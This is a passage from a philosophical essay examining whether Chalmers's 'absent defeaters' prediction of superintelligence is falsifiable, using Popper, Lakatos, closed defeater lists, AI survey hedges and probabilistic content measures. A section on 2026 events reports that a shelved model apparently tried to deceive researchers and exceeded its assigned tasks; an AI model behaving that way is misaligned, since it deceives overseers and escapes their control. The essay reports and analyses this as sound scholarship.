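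This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't fully answer Lakatos. If a theory includes the condition that nothing interferes, a planet that strays from its predicted path doesn't contradict the theory, even logically. A defender of Newton can reply, following Hempel, that the condition belongs to the application of the theory and not to the theory itself. Chalmers can't give that reply because he wrote the clause into his prediction. Lakatos's description therefore fits the prediction about AI++ better than it fits Newton's mechanics.

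The physicist in the story says what to look for each time, and somebody looks. The searches rule out the unseen planet, the dust cloud and the magnetic field, though not Newton's theory. An appeal to an unspecified defeater can't fail even in this limited way, because nobody has said what to look for.

### Good's forecast with the clause attached

A hypothetical prediction with a deadline earlier than 2410 shows how such a defence might go. Good thought it only more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by 2000, but suppose he had predicted flatly that, absent defeaters, one would be. When 2000 passed without one, had a defeater occurred?

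There had been no nuclear war, no disaster that stopped technical progress, and no worldwide ban on AI research. Computers had become far faster and cheaper since 1965. If the clause had covered only wars, disasters and bans, Good's forecast would have been false.

But funders in Britain and the United States cut their support for AI research in the 1970s, and money became scarce again in the late 1980s. Researchers call these periods AI winters. Disinclination is one of Chalmers's own examples of a defeater, so a defender could have argued in 2001 that people had been able to build the machine but unwilling to pay for it. There is evidence of the cuts apart from the missing machine. But even with the words "absent defeaters" attached to the prediction, a reader in 1965 could not have known whether a few years of low funding would excuse a failure, because the defender would have decided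 that only after the deadline had passed.

The same cuts also fit the opposite explanation. Funders lost interest partly because the results had disappointed them, so the lack of success helped cause the disinclination, which makes the cuts evidence that researchers lacked the capacity. Chalmers's remark about algorithms also supports this explanation, since people who don't know how to build a machine lack more than motivation. The defender could reply that better-funded researchers would have found the algorithms. The dispute would then be about what researchers had the capacity to discover, which is even harder to observe than what they had the capacity to build.

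A critic can estimate how long a delay the funding cuts could explain. Suppose funders had planned to spend 100 units a year from 1965 to 2000, or 3,500 in total, and that Good's machine needed all of it. If cuts halved spending for ten of those years, the shortfall was 500. Funders would make that up in five years at the normal rate, so the machine should have appeared by 2005. Even if funding had stopped completely for ten years, the shortfall would have been 1,000 and the machine should have appeared by 2010. It had not appeared by 2010.

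These figures are invented, and research progress doesn't follow spending so neatly. Cuts may also drive away people who never come back. But once defenders say how long the cuts delayed progress, they have a new predicted date, which can also pass. If they say only that there were cuts, they can excuse a delay of any length.

A forecaster can also withdraw a prediction before its deadline. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted in a 1996 article that there would be a singularity by 2021. Chalmers noted in 2010 that the article was by then marked "obsolete", and that in later work Yudkowsky endorsed neither the date nor the argument from hardware trends.

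### The charge against forecasts of doom

Recent critics accuse Yudkowsky of being much less willing to give up his views on the dangers of AI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares. The book argues that AIs trained by methods like today's will have goals alien to people, and that once they are more powerful than humans they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

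Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory about future systems also make testable predictions about earlier ones; they don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They find no such predictions in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might likewise be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares respond to each apparent counterexample by insisting that their theory was compatible with it all along.

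The three critics run an AI company, Mechanize, and published the essay on its website. They begin by noting that their opponents think the company's work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in finding such forecasts empty, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

They write that the theory makes no testable predictions, but this is in tension with their claim that it would "most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely or never catch AIs doing. If the theory does predict that, evidence can count against it, and their complaint is really about how its defenders treat the evidence. Popper made a similar distinction between Marxism, which made testable predictions that its followers later explained away, and psychoanalysis, which he thought had never made any.

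Much of the charge doesn't apply to Chalmers. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what superintelligent machines would do. Chalmers predicts only that such machines will exist, and he thinks the result could be a cure for all known diseases or the end of the human race. The motives of today's chatbots therefore have little bearing on his conclusion, except as a clue to whether later machines would want to build successors. Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't set out its premises clearly, which isn't true of Chalmers's argument, since he numbers his premises.

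The demand for predictions about earlier systems does apply to someone who defends the conclusion about AI++ but won't commit to any predictions about systems built before 2410. The proportionality thesis might meet this demand, because it connects intelligence with design ability and people can look for that connection in existing machines. The complaint about defenders who find every result compatible with their theory also applies, at least to those who treat any obstacle as a defeater once it has appeared.

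### Häggström against crude uses of Popper

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, warned against careless appeals to falsifiability in a 2017 blog post. He uses the word "vulgopopperian" for someone who uses an asymmetry between two competing hypotheses to put the whole burden of proof on the one they dislike. The post grew out of a dispute with two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi. Häggström set out one hypothesis that human technology cannot achieve superintelligence by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck, and another that superintelligence is within reach by then if progress continues "unhampered".

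According to Häggström, Lappin and Dubhashi treated superintelligence like a black swan. They assumed it was out of reach until somebody built it, and dismissed arguments that it was within reach as showing a "mere logical possibility". Häggström imagines an opponent who reverses the burden of proof, arguing that if superintelligence is out of reach there must be some provable obstacle, and that we should assume it is within reach until somebody finds one. He considers both positions equally arbitrary.

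Dubhashi also compared the worry to the fear that a black hole might appear at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and destroy the world. Häggström replied that physicists had given strong arguments that the danger at CERN was small, whereas people who dismissed the danger from AI had only a hunch.

The logical form of a hypothesis doesn't settle how likely it is. "Someone will one day beat today's marathon record" has no deadline, so no amount of waiting can refute it, but there is good reason to believe it. "Nobody will ever beat today's marathon record" is easy to refute and very probably false. Anyone who rejected the first claim as unfalsifiable and accepted the second by default would probably be wrong about both.

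Hedging makes a claim less informative, and Häggström's second hypothesis is hedged. If 2100 comes without superintelligence, a defender could say that somebody had hampered progress. Since the hypothesis is about what technology could achieve, the defender could also say that superintelligence had been within reach but nobody had chosen to build it. Häggström admits that his hypotheses are vague and sets the problem aside. He can do that because he is asking who has to provide evidence, but the vagueness matters to anyone asking what would refute the second hypothesis.

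### What "unfalsifiable" implies

Popper thought an unfalsifiable claim could still be true or valuable. He writes that science often errs and that pseudo-science may happen to stumble on the truth. He thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was of considerable importance and might one day become part of a testable psychology. His criterion also places mathematics and logic outside empirical science. Chalmers calls his own discussion speculative and says that numbered premises let opponents see what they would have to deny. His argument can be useful philosophy in that way, but its conclusion is about which machines will exist, so it is reasonable to ask what it rules out.

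Some versions of the conclusion are untestable only for now. A prediction with a date and a fixed list of defeaters is already falsifiable in Popper's logical sense, although nobody can test it until the date arrives. Waiting won't make the conclusion testable if it has no date or if its "absent defeaters" clause is a catch-all.

Chalmers's own definition of defeaters is harder to classify as testable or untestable. Machines that failed to build better successors despite ample resources and strong motivation would contradict the prediction. People in 2410 could reject it without being certain it was false, as Rutherford did with Thomson's model. But they would need to agree beforehand on how much effort shows that the machines were really trying, and which shortages are serious enough to excuse a failure. Otherwise, a defender could always claim that the machines needed slightly more effort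 or resources.

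## Naming the defeaters in advance

The most direct way to rule out such excuses is to list every defeater before the deadline and accept no others afterwards. The "absent defeaters" clause then hedges the prediction only against the defeaters on the list.

### How medical researchers fill in a hedge

Researchers already work with lists of this kind. In *Ceteris Paribus-Laws: A Naturalistic Account*, the philosopher Robert Kowalenko discusses the example that smoking during pregnancy harms a newborn's lungs, other things being equal. To test this, researchers in Australia, Norway and Britain measured what fraction of the time a newborn spends breathing out passes before the airflow peaks. A low fraction is a sign of obstructed airways.

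The Australian researchers began with 13 factors that might affect the fraction, and eight had no significant effect. The other five were the mother's smoking, the baby's age and breathing rate, asthma in the family, and high blood pressure in the mother. The researchers put these five into a statistical model to separate the effect of smoking from the rest. As Kowalenko reads their results, smoking more than ten cigarettes a day lowers the fraction by 0.049, other things being equal.

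Kowalenko takes the "other things" to be the factors that the researchers controlled for. He grants that they left out indefinitely many conditions, but argues that by listing some, they implied that the rest make no relevant difference, as far as the evidence goes. To refute them, a critic has to show that something missing from the list matters, not just that the list is short.

The best argument for a closed list of defeaters is that it gives the prediction empirical content. Someone who lists four events and stops there implies that nothing else will prevent AI++ before the deadline, and that could turn out to be wrong.

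### Chalmers's examples as a closed list

Chalmers writes that defeaters "include" disasters, disinclination and active prevention, which leaves the list open. Later in the same paper he adds resource limitations, so the first three were not a complete list.

A closed version might read as follows. There will be AI++ by the end of 2410, unless one of these things happens first:

1. A war or a technological accident kills at least a tenth of the world's population within ten years, or halves the world's production of advanced chips for at least fifty years.
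2. Governments that control at least 90% of the world's computing power ban the building of more intelligent AI for at least fifty years, and they punish or shut down developers who break the ban.
3. Worldwide spending on AI research, adjusted for inflation, stays below a tenth of its earlier peak for at least fifty years.
4. For at least fifty years, every AI+ system openly refuses to design a more intelligent successor.

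The thresholds are arbitrary, though fifty years matches the reading of "decades" behind the 2410 deadline. The list omits resource shortages because people disagree about whether they are defeaters. The fourth entry requires every AI+ system to refuse because one willing system might be enough for a singularity. Chalmers considers the reply that a singularity would be inevitable if a single AI+ greatly valued building its successors. He thinks this may well be right if that system comes first, but that otherwise other AI+ systems might keep it under control.

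Observers could check each entry without first asking why there is no AI++. Historians can count deaths, and economists can add up research budgets. The fourth entry is the hardest to check, and it deliberately leaves out machines that only pretend to try. Chalmers could fairly object that secret reluctance is a real motivational defeater, but nobody could ever disprove it, so a list that included it would be hardly better than the original clause.

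The table gives the verdicts. Except in the first row, there is no AI++ by the end of 2410, and no listed event has occurred unless the row mentions one.

| What happens | What observers would check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI++ arrives in time | What the machine can do | Claim holds |
| A nuclear war kills a fifth of humanity | Death tolls | Claim released |
| Governments enforce a worldwide ban for sixty years | Laws, prosecutions, closures | Claim released |
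| Governments enforce a worldwide ban for ten years | The same records | Claim refuted |
| Research continues at full strength, but returns diminish | Budgets, and the machines' record of cooperation | Claim refuted |
| Populations shrink for two centuries until there are too few engineers | Census records | Claim refuted |

"Released" means that the prediction is void, like a bet on a cancelled match. Read literally, "AI++ by 2410 unless there is a war" is true if there is a war, but the forecaster would have shown no insight into AI.

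The closed list makes the biggest difference in the row about diminishing returns. Under Chalmers's own definition, people would have to find out whether the machines had been unable to build better successors or unwilling to. With the closed list, the prediction is false in either case if the machines never openly refused and funding continued.

Any threshold will sometimes produce an odd result. Astronauts landed on the moon six times between 1969 and 1972, and then nobody landed there for more than fifty years. There was no ban or disaster, and the most likely explanation is that governments lost interest. NASA's spending fell by about two thirds in real terms between 1966 and 1975. Suppose someone had predicted in 1972 that there would be another landing by 2000 unless spending fell by nine tenths. The prediction would have failed, even though the exception was meant to cover a loss of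 interest. The forecaster could object that two thirds is a large cut, but could not change the threshold afterwards.

### Why the list is probably incomplete

As the last row of the table shows, the prediction is false if populations shrink until there are too few engineers, even though nothing was wrong with Chalmers's reasoning about intelligence. A closed list therefore leaves the prediction open to the other half of Lange's dilemma, the risk of being false. Adding entries makes the prediction safer but less informative.

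It isn't clear that anyone could list enough defeaters in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that however many exceptions to "birds can fly" a finite list excludes, there will be more. Even a list that covered penguins, broken wings and oily feathers would miss moulting ducks, which shed all their flight feathers at once and can't fly for several weeks. It would also miss newly hatched chicks and a healthy pigeon in a box too small for it to open its wings.

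People can improve a list of exceptions about birds by watching birds. After enough years, new exceptions will be rare, and the list may be good enough for most purposes. The Australian researchers could likewise drop eight factors because they had measured them in many babies. But nobody can study a hundred past intelligence explosions to see what stopped them, so whoever lists the defeaters has to rely largely on imagination.

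In 1961, the philosophers John Canfield and Keith Lehrer argued that even the laws of physics face this problem when used in explanations. Their example is the law that a thread breaks if it carries more weight than it can bear. Suppose a thread breaks at a pull of 10 newtons, and someone hangs a 12-newton iron weight on it. A magnet above the weight lifts it with 3 newtons, so the pull on the thread is only 9 newtons and it holds. To save the law, one can add that there is no magnet. But a balloon tied to the weight would have the same effect, so one also has to add that nothing else interferes, which is another hedge that needs spelling out. Canfield and Lehrer concluded that any attempt to eliminate such hedges by defining them leads to an infinite regress of hedges.

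The exclusions can also be too broad. A weak magnet that lifts with 1 newton leaves a pull of 11, and the thread still breaks. Someone who had excluded all magnets would have withdrawn a prediction that was about to come true. Excluding all large wars could have the same effect. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population and sped up the development of electronic computers. A larger war might kill a tenth of humanity and still speed up AI, because each side feared that the other would get it first. Under the closed list, the prediction would no longer apply after such a war, even if the war had done nothing to prevent AI++.

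Physicists can escape the regress by writing that the thread breaks if the total pull on it exceeds 10 newtons. This covers magnets, balloons and supporting hands, much as "external boundary stresses" covered everything that might push on Lange's metal bar. It works because all these influences add up to one quantity, which a spring balance can measure. Intelligence explosion arguments can't do the same, because wars, bans and shrinking populations have no common unit, and no instrument measures an unused capacity.

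### Lange's two replies

Lange has two replies to the complaint that such lists never end, and a defender of Chalmers could use both. One is that scientists need to exclude only non-negligible interferences. The moon's gravity changes the pull on the thread by less than a millionth, so nobody has to mention it. Kowalenko takes a similar view of the factors researchers leave out.

A cause that is unlikely to prevent AI++ might still prevent it completely, whereas a small effect on a thread stays small. For Chalmers's prediction, "negligible" therefore has to mean improbable, and small probabilities add up over four centuries. Suppose fifty possible causes are missing from the list, and each independently has a 1% chance of preventing AI++ by 2410. Each looks negligible on its own, but the chance that none of them prevents it is 0.99^50, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at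 least one makes the prediction false. Lange's reply would work if there were only two or three such causes, but nobody knows how many there are.

Lange's other reply is to compare laws to rules. He argues that experts share an unwritten understanding of what a hedge means, just as people must share an unwritten understanding of any rule they follow.

Earman and Roberts accept the point about rules but deny that it applies to laws. Nobody can state all the rules for using the word "red", but someone who says that a particular apple is red has made a complete statement and can't add later that it didn't cover apples painted green. This supports the closed list, whose author doesn't have to define "war" or "chip" exactly. People only have to understand the words well enough to see that no further exceptions are allowed.

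Earman and Roberts also object that astrologers could defend themselves in the same way as Lange. Suppose an astrologer claims that, other things being equal, the time of birth determines personality. Shown a timid person whose chart promises courage, the astrologer replies that only trained practitioners can tell when the connection holds. Lange thinks that scientists, unlike astrologers, really do have this kind of understanding, because they agree on what a hypothesis commits them to. This doesn't satisfy Earman and Roberts, who worry that a whole community might quietly shift its standards.

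The timing of the experts' judgments matters more than whether they agree. Suppose ten astrologers receive a hundred birth charts without the personalities and have to mark the ones they expect their theory to get wrong. If they all mark the same eight, they share an understanding of the exceptions, and they have also committed their theory to being right about the other 92. If they see the personalities first, they may agree just as well, but their agreement doesn't test the theory. An unwritten hedge is therefore acceptable if people apply it before they know the outcome.

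Chalmers's clause could pass such a test if AI researchers judged a range of imaginary cases now and left their verdicts for people in 2410. As far as anyone knows, they haven't, and the evidence from hedges already in use is not encouraging.

### Two hedges in use

Surveys of AI researchers contain a hedge much like Chalmers's. In a 2022 questionnaire, the research group AI Impacts asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used the same condition when they surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

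The condition doesn't list disruptions or set a threshold for "major". A nuclear war would clearly count. A ban on AI research alone is harder to classify, because the rest of science could carry on and people who thought AI dangerous might not call the ban negative. Chalmers's clause definitely covers the ban, so the two hedges differ on one of his main examples.

The surveyors dealt with lack of interest in another way, by telling respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption. For 39 narrower tasks, they defined "feasible" as what one of the best-resourced laboratories could do in under a year if it chose to, and they asked respondents to ignore whether it would. A defender therefore couldn't later use the laboratories' lack of interest as an excuse.

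One result gives a hint of how much the condition about disruption affected the answers. The survey instead asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, and this question didn't include the condition. The two milestones sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers are about 70 years apart. They mention the missing condition as one possible reason, and note that respondents who got the question about occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs.

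The no-disruption condition can hardly explain the whole gap. The researchers' forecasts put the chance of machines being able to do every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so perhaps 30% by 2037. They put the chance of automating every occupation by 2037 at only 10%. If the two milestones are really the same and a major disruption would rule both out, the chance of no disruption must be one third, because 30% times one third is 10%. The researchers would have had to think that science would probably suffer a major disruption within 14 years. Few of them can have believed that, so the wording and order of the questions probably mattered more.

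In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes a bolder claim with a shorter hedge. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological efforts don't effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where one pours decides which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if one keeps pouring.

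Bostrom points out that the conjecture is not a tautology and describes two ways it could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people to develop, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere.

In Bostrom's second case, governments ban AI forever while the rest of science goes on. If no other technology could provide superintelligence, his conjecture would be false. Chalmers's prediction would survive the same ban, because the ban is a defeater. Bostrom allows only one exception, the end of research in general, so more events could prove him wrong. He also suggests looking for the exceptions if the conjecture isn't strictly true, so in effect he starts with a closed list and expects to correct it.

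But Bostrom gives no date, so waiting alone could never refute the conjecture, even though its hedge is short and definite.

Bostrom's reasoning also suggests that a ban on AI+ would become harder to enforce the longer it lasted. He expects general progress to make a neglected technology so easy that even a tiny effort would succeed. Suppose building AI+ would cost $10 billion when a ban begins, and progress in other fields halves that cost every three years. After thirty years it would cost about $10 million, which a small group could raise in secret. Chalmers himself doubts that people could keep up such prevention indefinitely.

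### Active prevention in 2026

In late 2026, AI companies held back a model and discussed limits on future ones. These are useful test cases for "active prevention", because people can decide now whether they qualify, long before anyone knows whether there will be AI++ by 2410.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. It released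 GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Chalmers's defeaters stop people or machines from creating intelligent systems, so OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had already built, does not count as one by itself. A defender of the open clause could call the decision active prevention because the company deliberately held back a more capable system, but it would matter to Chalmers's argument only if it also kept the model from helping to build its successors. Even then, the delay was short, because the next Astra model came out about a month after the planned launch.

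The proposals that followed come closer to what Chalmers had in mind. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wanted companies to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

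On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Their limits would apply to how far AI surpasses people, which is also how Chalmers defines AI++, so a strict and permanent limit would prevent AI++ by design. But Altman and Brockman expect the limits to loosen as safety methods improve.

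Anthropic, a rival company, has made similar statements. In September it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for coordination on pacing. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to work with other companies on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

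None of these statements meets the second entry on the closed list, because no government had banned anything and the companies were still discussing what to measure. Progress hadn't slowed either. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the length of software tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Under the open clause, though, someone in 2410 could quote Altman and Brockman as evidence that developers had been reluctant to build superintelligence since 2026.

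Anyone listing defeaters in advance has to say how long a slowdown must last to count as one. A six-month pause would be dramatic at the pace of 2026, when task lengths more than tripled in that time. But six months is only 1/800 of the four centuries that Chalmers's prediction allows, and a pause that short could excuse the prediction's failure only if AI++ would otherwise have arrived in the last few months before the deadline.

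Limits that loosen in steps are harder to judge. Suppose getting from AI+ to AI++ takes fifteen steps, and developers wait five years before each one for better safeguards. The waiting alone takes 75 years, which is 25 more than the third premise allows if "decades" means fifty years. Each wait is short, and nobody ever decides against building AI++. The closed list does not count these waits as defeaters, but many people would say the developers had actively prevented AI++ from arriving on time.

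The author also has to say how many developers must slow down. If one company stops and its rivals don't, the rivals will probably reach AI++ instead. Even a very wide ban may only delay it. If better methods halve the computing power needed for any given advance every year, developers outside the ban with a tenth of the computing power would be about 3.3 years behind, and those with a hundredth about 6.6 years behind. On these assumptions, the 90% threshold in the closed list is far too low, because a ban that delayed AI++ by little more than three years would void the prediction.

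One remedy is to extend the deadline instead of voiding the prediction. The deadline would move one year later for every year in which an enforced limit held back all the leading developers. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would not extend it, because other developers carried on. The fifteen waits would move the deadline from 2410 to 2485.

Observers would still have to check that a limit was holding developers back. Kaplan doubts that a limit on perplexity alone would. He argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that companies would respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the measure doesn't capture. Developers could then keep to the limit while their models became more intelligent, so such a limit should not move the deadline.

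## How much the hedged claim says, and how likely it makes superintelligence

Philosophers can measure how much information a prediction loses with each defeater on the list. The same figures help estimate how likely superintelligence is without assuming that nothing will get in the way.

### Content as one minus probability

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper argues from the rules of probability that the more content a statement has, meaning the more possibilities it rules out, the less probable it is. His example is a forecast of rain on Friday and fine weather on Saturday. Suppose rain on Friday has a 40% chance, a fine Saturday has a 50% chance, and neither affects the other. The chance of both is 20%, so someone who forecasts both gives more information than someone who forecasts only the rain, but is more likely to be wrong. Popper concluded that scientists can't be aiming for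 high probability, because they are most interested in theories with high content.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) turned this relation into a measure in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, where they defined the content of a statement as one minus its probability. The forecast of rain then has a content of 0.6, and the forecast for both days 0.8.

Their example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be one of four kinds, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. A report that the first person is a young man and the second a young woman rules out 60 of them. If all 64 are equally probable, the report has a content of 60/64, or about 0.94. The weakest informative report rules out one result and has a content of about 0.02. The equation 17 × 19 = 323 rules out nothing, so its content is zero. A contradiction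 rules out every result and has a content of 1, but it is, in their words, "too informative to be true", so high content alone doesn't make a claim useful.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel used logical probabilities, which depend on the structure of a language and not on anyone's evidence about the world. Nobody can work out the chance of AI++ that way, so the figures below are one imaginary forecaster's degrees of belief, and the contents calculated from them are relative to that forecaster.

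Let S be the claim that there will be AI++ by the end of 2410, and let D be the claim that one of the listed defeaters will happen first. The forecaster gives D a 30% chance. If no listed defeater happens, the forecaster gives S an 80% chance. If one does happen, S still has a 10% chance, since people might recover from a war or lift a ban in time. Out of 100 possible histories, the forecaster therefore expects these numbers:

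| | AI++ by 2410 | No AI++ by 2410 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listed defeater | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| A listed defeater happens first | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

The unhedged claim, S, is true in 59 of the 100 histories, so its probability is 0.59 and its content is 0.41. The hedged claim, "D or S", is false only in the 14 histories that have neither a listed defeater nor AI++, so its probability is 0.86 and its content is 0.14. The hedge therefore removes about two thirds of the content.

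Asserting S amounts to asserting both that there will be AI++ if no defeater happens and that there will be AI++ even if one does. Carnap and Bar-Hillel prove that the contents of two claims add up when no history falsifies both. No history falsifies both of these, so the content of S is 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41. Chalmers asserts the first claim, with content 0.14, and gives up the second, with content 0.27. Carnap and Bar-Hillel also show that the first claim has exactly as much content as S adds for someone who already knows that there will be no defeater. Such a person starts with 70 possible histories, and learning S eliminates 14 of them.

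The content is as low as 0.14 partly because this forecaster already believes most of what Chalmers argues. A sceptic might also give D a 30% chance but think that AI++ has only a 10% chance even without a defeater. For this sceptic, "D or S" is false in 63 histories out of 100, so its content is 0.63. Low content for one person may therefore just mean that this person agrees with the claim, since a claim is empty only if it has no content for anybody.

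If D means "whatever prevents S", every history without AI++ counts as one with a defeater, leaving aside failures with no cause. The 14 histories then move to the lower row of the table, and the claim's content falls to zero. It would also fall to zero with the sceptic's starting figures, or anyone else's. This is a numerical version of Massimo Pigliucci's complaint in his piece for the IEET.

### Why a longer list never adds content

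Of the 27 excused failures, wars and accidents might account for 12, bans for nine, a collapse in research spending for four, and a refusal by the machines for two. As the forecaster adds these four entries to the closed list one by one, the content of the claim falls from 0.41 to 0.29, 0.20, 0.16 and finally 0.14.

Adding shrinking populations as a fifth entry might excuse three more failures and lower the content to 0.11. If populations shrink only after wars that are already on the list, the content would stay at 0.14. The content could not rise, because a new exception never makes the claim false in a history where it was true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel prove the general rule that "p or q" never has more content than p alone or q alone.

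Adding a defeater to the list can raise or lower the chance of AI++ given that no listed defeater happens. Suppose populations shrink in four of the 70 histories that had no listed defeater, and AI++ arrives in only one of those four. Adding shrinking populations to the list leaves 66 histories, 55 of which have AI++, so the chance rises from 80% to 83%.

A badly chosen entry has the opposite effect. Suppose the forecaster lists any large regional war, and ten of the 70 histories contain one. If such wars speed up research so much that AI++ arrives in all ten, removing them leaves 46 successes in 60 histories, and the chance falls to 77%. The content stays at 0.14 because the new entry removes no failures.

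A forecaster who wants to be right is therefore tempted to keep adding to the list of defeaters anything associated with failure to reach AI++. If this continues to the end, the list covers everything that could prevent AI++, and the chance of AI++ in the absence of defeaters is 100%.

### What a war would do to the claim

So far the hedged claim has been "D or S", but there is reason to doubt that people mean this by "absent defeaters, S". Gemes, in *A New Theory of Content I*, objects to the view, shared by Popper and Carnap, that a statement's content is everything that follows from it. On that view, any two statements p and q share some content, because "p or q" follows from each. Someone who predicts only a nuclear war has then also asserted Chalmers's conclusion, since "there will be a defeater or there will be AI++" follows from "there will be a nuclear war". Few people would say that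 person agrees with Chalmers about superintelligence.

There are at least four ways to understand the claim, and they have different implications if a defeater happens. Suppose a war in 2150 kills a fifth of humanity, and there is no AI++ by 2410.

A material conditional, "if p, then q", is false only when p is true and q is false. Read this way, "If there is no defeater, there will be AI++" is equivalent to "D or S", and the war makes it true.

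A conditional assertion works like the bet on a cancelled match. The forecaster asserts S only on condition that no defeater happens, so the war makes the claim void. In the forecaster's 100 histories, the material conditional is true in 86, including the 30 in which a defeater happened. The conditional assertion counts as right or wrong only in the other 70, and it is right in 56 of them.

The forecaster might also have meant only that AI++ has an 80% chance if no defeater happens. The war does not change this conditional probability, so a forecaster who gave it in 2026 could defend it just as well after the war. But it has to remain the 2026 figure, because nobody can recalculate it once the war is known. The conditional probability is the chance that AI++ arrives and no defeater happens, divided by the chance that no defeater happens. After the war both chances are zero, so the ratio is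 undefined.

Finally, the claim might be the counterfactual that there would have been AI++ by 2410 if there had been no war. People could still argue about this after the war. The counterfactual would be plausible if each generation of AI+ had been 10% more intelligent than the last until 2150, but not if research had made no progress since 2050. Neither record would settle whether it was true, because no one can rerun the years after 2150 without the war.

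| How to understand the claim | War in 2150, no AI++ by 2410 | No defeater, no AI++ by 2410 | If the chance of D rises from 30% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional ("D or S") | True | False | Content falls from 0.14 to 0.02 |
| Conditional assertion | Void | False | A verdict in 10 histories instead of 70 |
| Conditional probability | Unchanged | Less credible, but not refuted | Stays at 0.8 |
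| Counterfactual | Still open to argument | False | No direct effect |

In the last column, only the chance of D changes. Ten of 100 histories then have no listed defeater, and AI++ arrives in eight of those ten, which is still 80%. But "D or S" is false in only two histories, so its probability is now 0.98. A forecaster could be almost certain of the material conditional just because they are almost certain that a listed defeater will occur.

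If there were no defeater and AI++ did not exist in 2410, that would refute every version of the claim except the one that gives a conditional probability. A probability of 80%, for example, allows for a 20% chance that AI++ does not arrive. Its absence would still favour a rival estimate of 20% over this one, because that outcome was four times as likely under the rival estimate.

### The version that fits Chalmers's text

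Chalmers writes that the conclusion of his argument for the third premise follows "by logic and mathematical induction". Someone can reason this way after assuming that there will be no defeaters, and work through the premises to AI++ without claiming anything about what happens if the assumption is false. So the phrase doesn't show that the claim is a material conditional (the "if" of elementary logic), though it might suggest one.

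Chalmers's reply to Jesse Prinz gives a better reason to reject the material conditional. If Chalmers's conclusion were "D or S", Prinz's suggestion that humanity may destroy itself first would be evidence in its favour, because a higher chance of D makes "D or S" more probable. But Chalmers responded by falling back on his "limited conclusion", which suggests that his claim does not apply if there is a catastrophe.

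The counterfactual doesn't fit his wording either, since he writes about what will happen, not what would have happened. He also gives no probability for his conclusion, and his estimate for human-level AI before 2100 doesn't include the words "absent defeaters".

The hedged claim is best read as a conditional assertion, since Chalmers puts the clause in brackets after the plain sentence "There will be AI++" and leaves the likelihood of defeaters to be argued "on other grounds". The conditional probability is still useful as a measure of how confident someone should be before making the assertion.

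It also helps in judging how well the three premises support the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an approach, going back to Ernest Adams, in which the uncertainty of a conditional is one minus its conditional probability. In a valid inference, the conclusion's uncertainty is never greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If each of Chalmers's three premises has a 93% chance of holding when there are no defeaters, each has an uncertainty of 0.07, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.21. Multiplying the three chances gives about 0.80, the figure in the example.

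However, hedged premises can't always be chained together the way strict ones can. Penguins are birds, and birds can normally fly, but it doesn't follow that penguins normally can. Each step has to take account of how the earlier ones came about. For instance, the 93% for the second premise has to be the chance of AI+ given the kind of AI that people would actually build first. Chalmers points out that improving brain emulation beyond a certain point would not clearly produce more intelligent systems. If emulation is the most likely route to AI, a figure based on learning algorithms could be too high.

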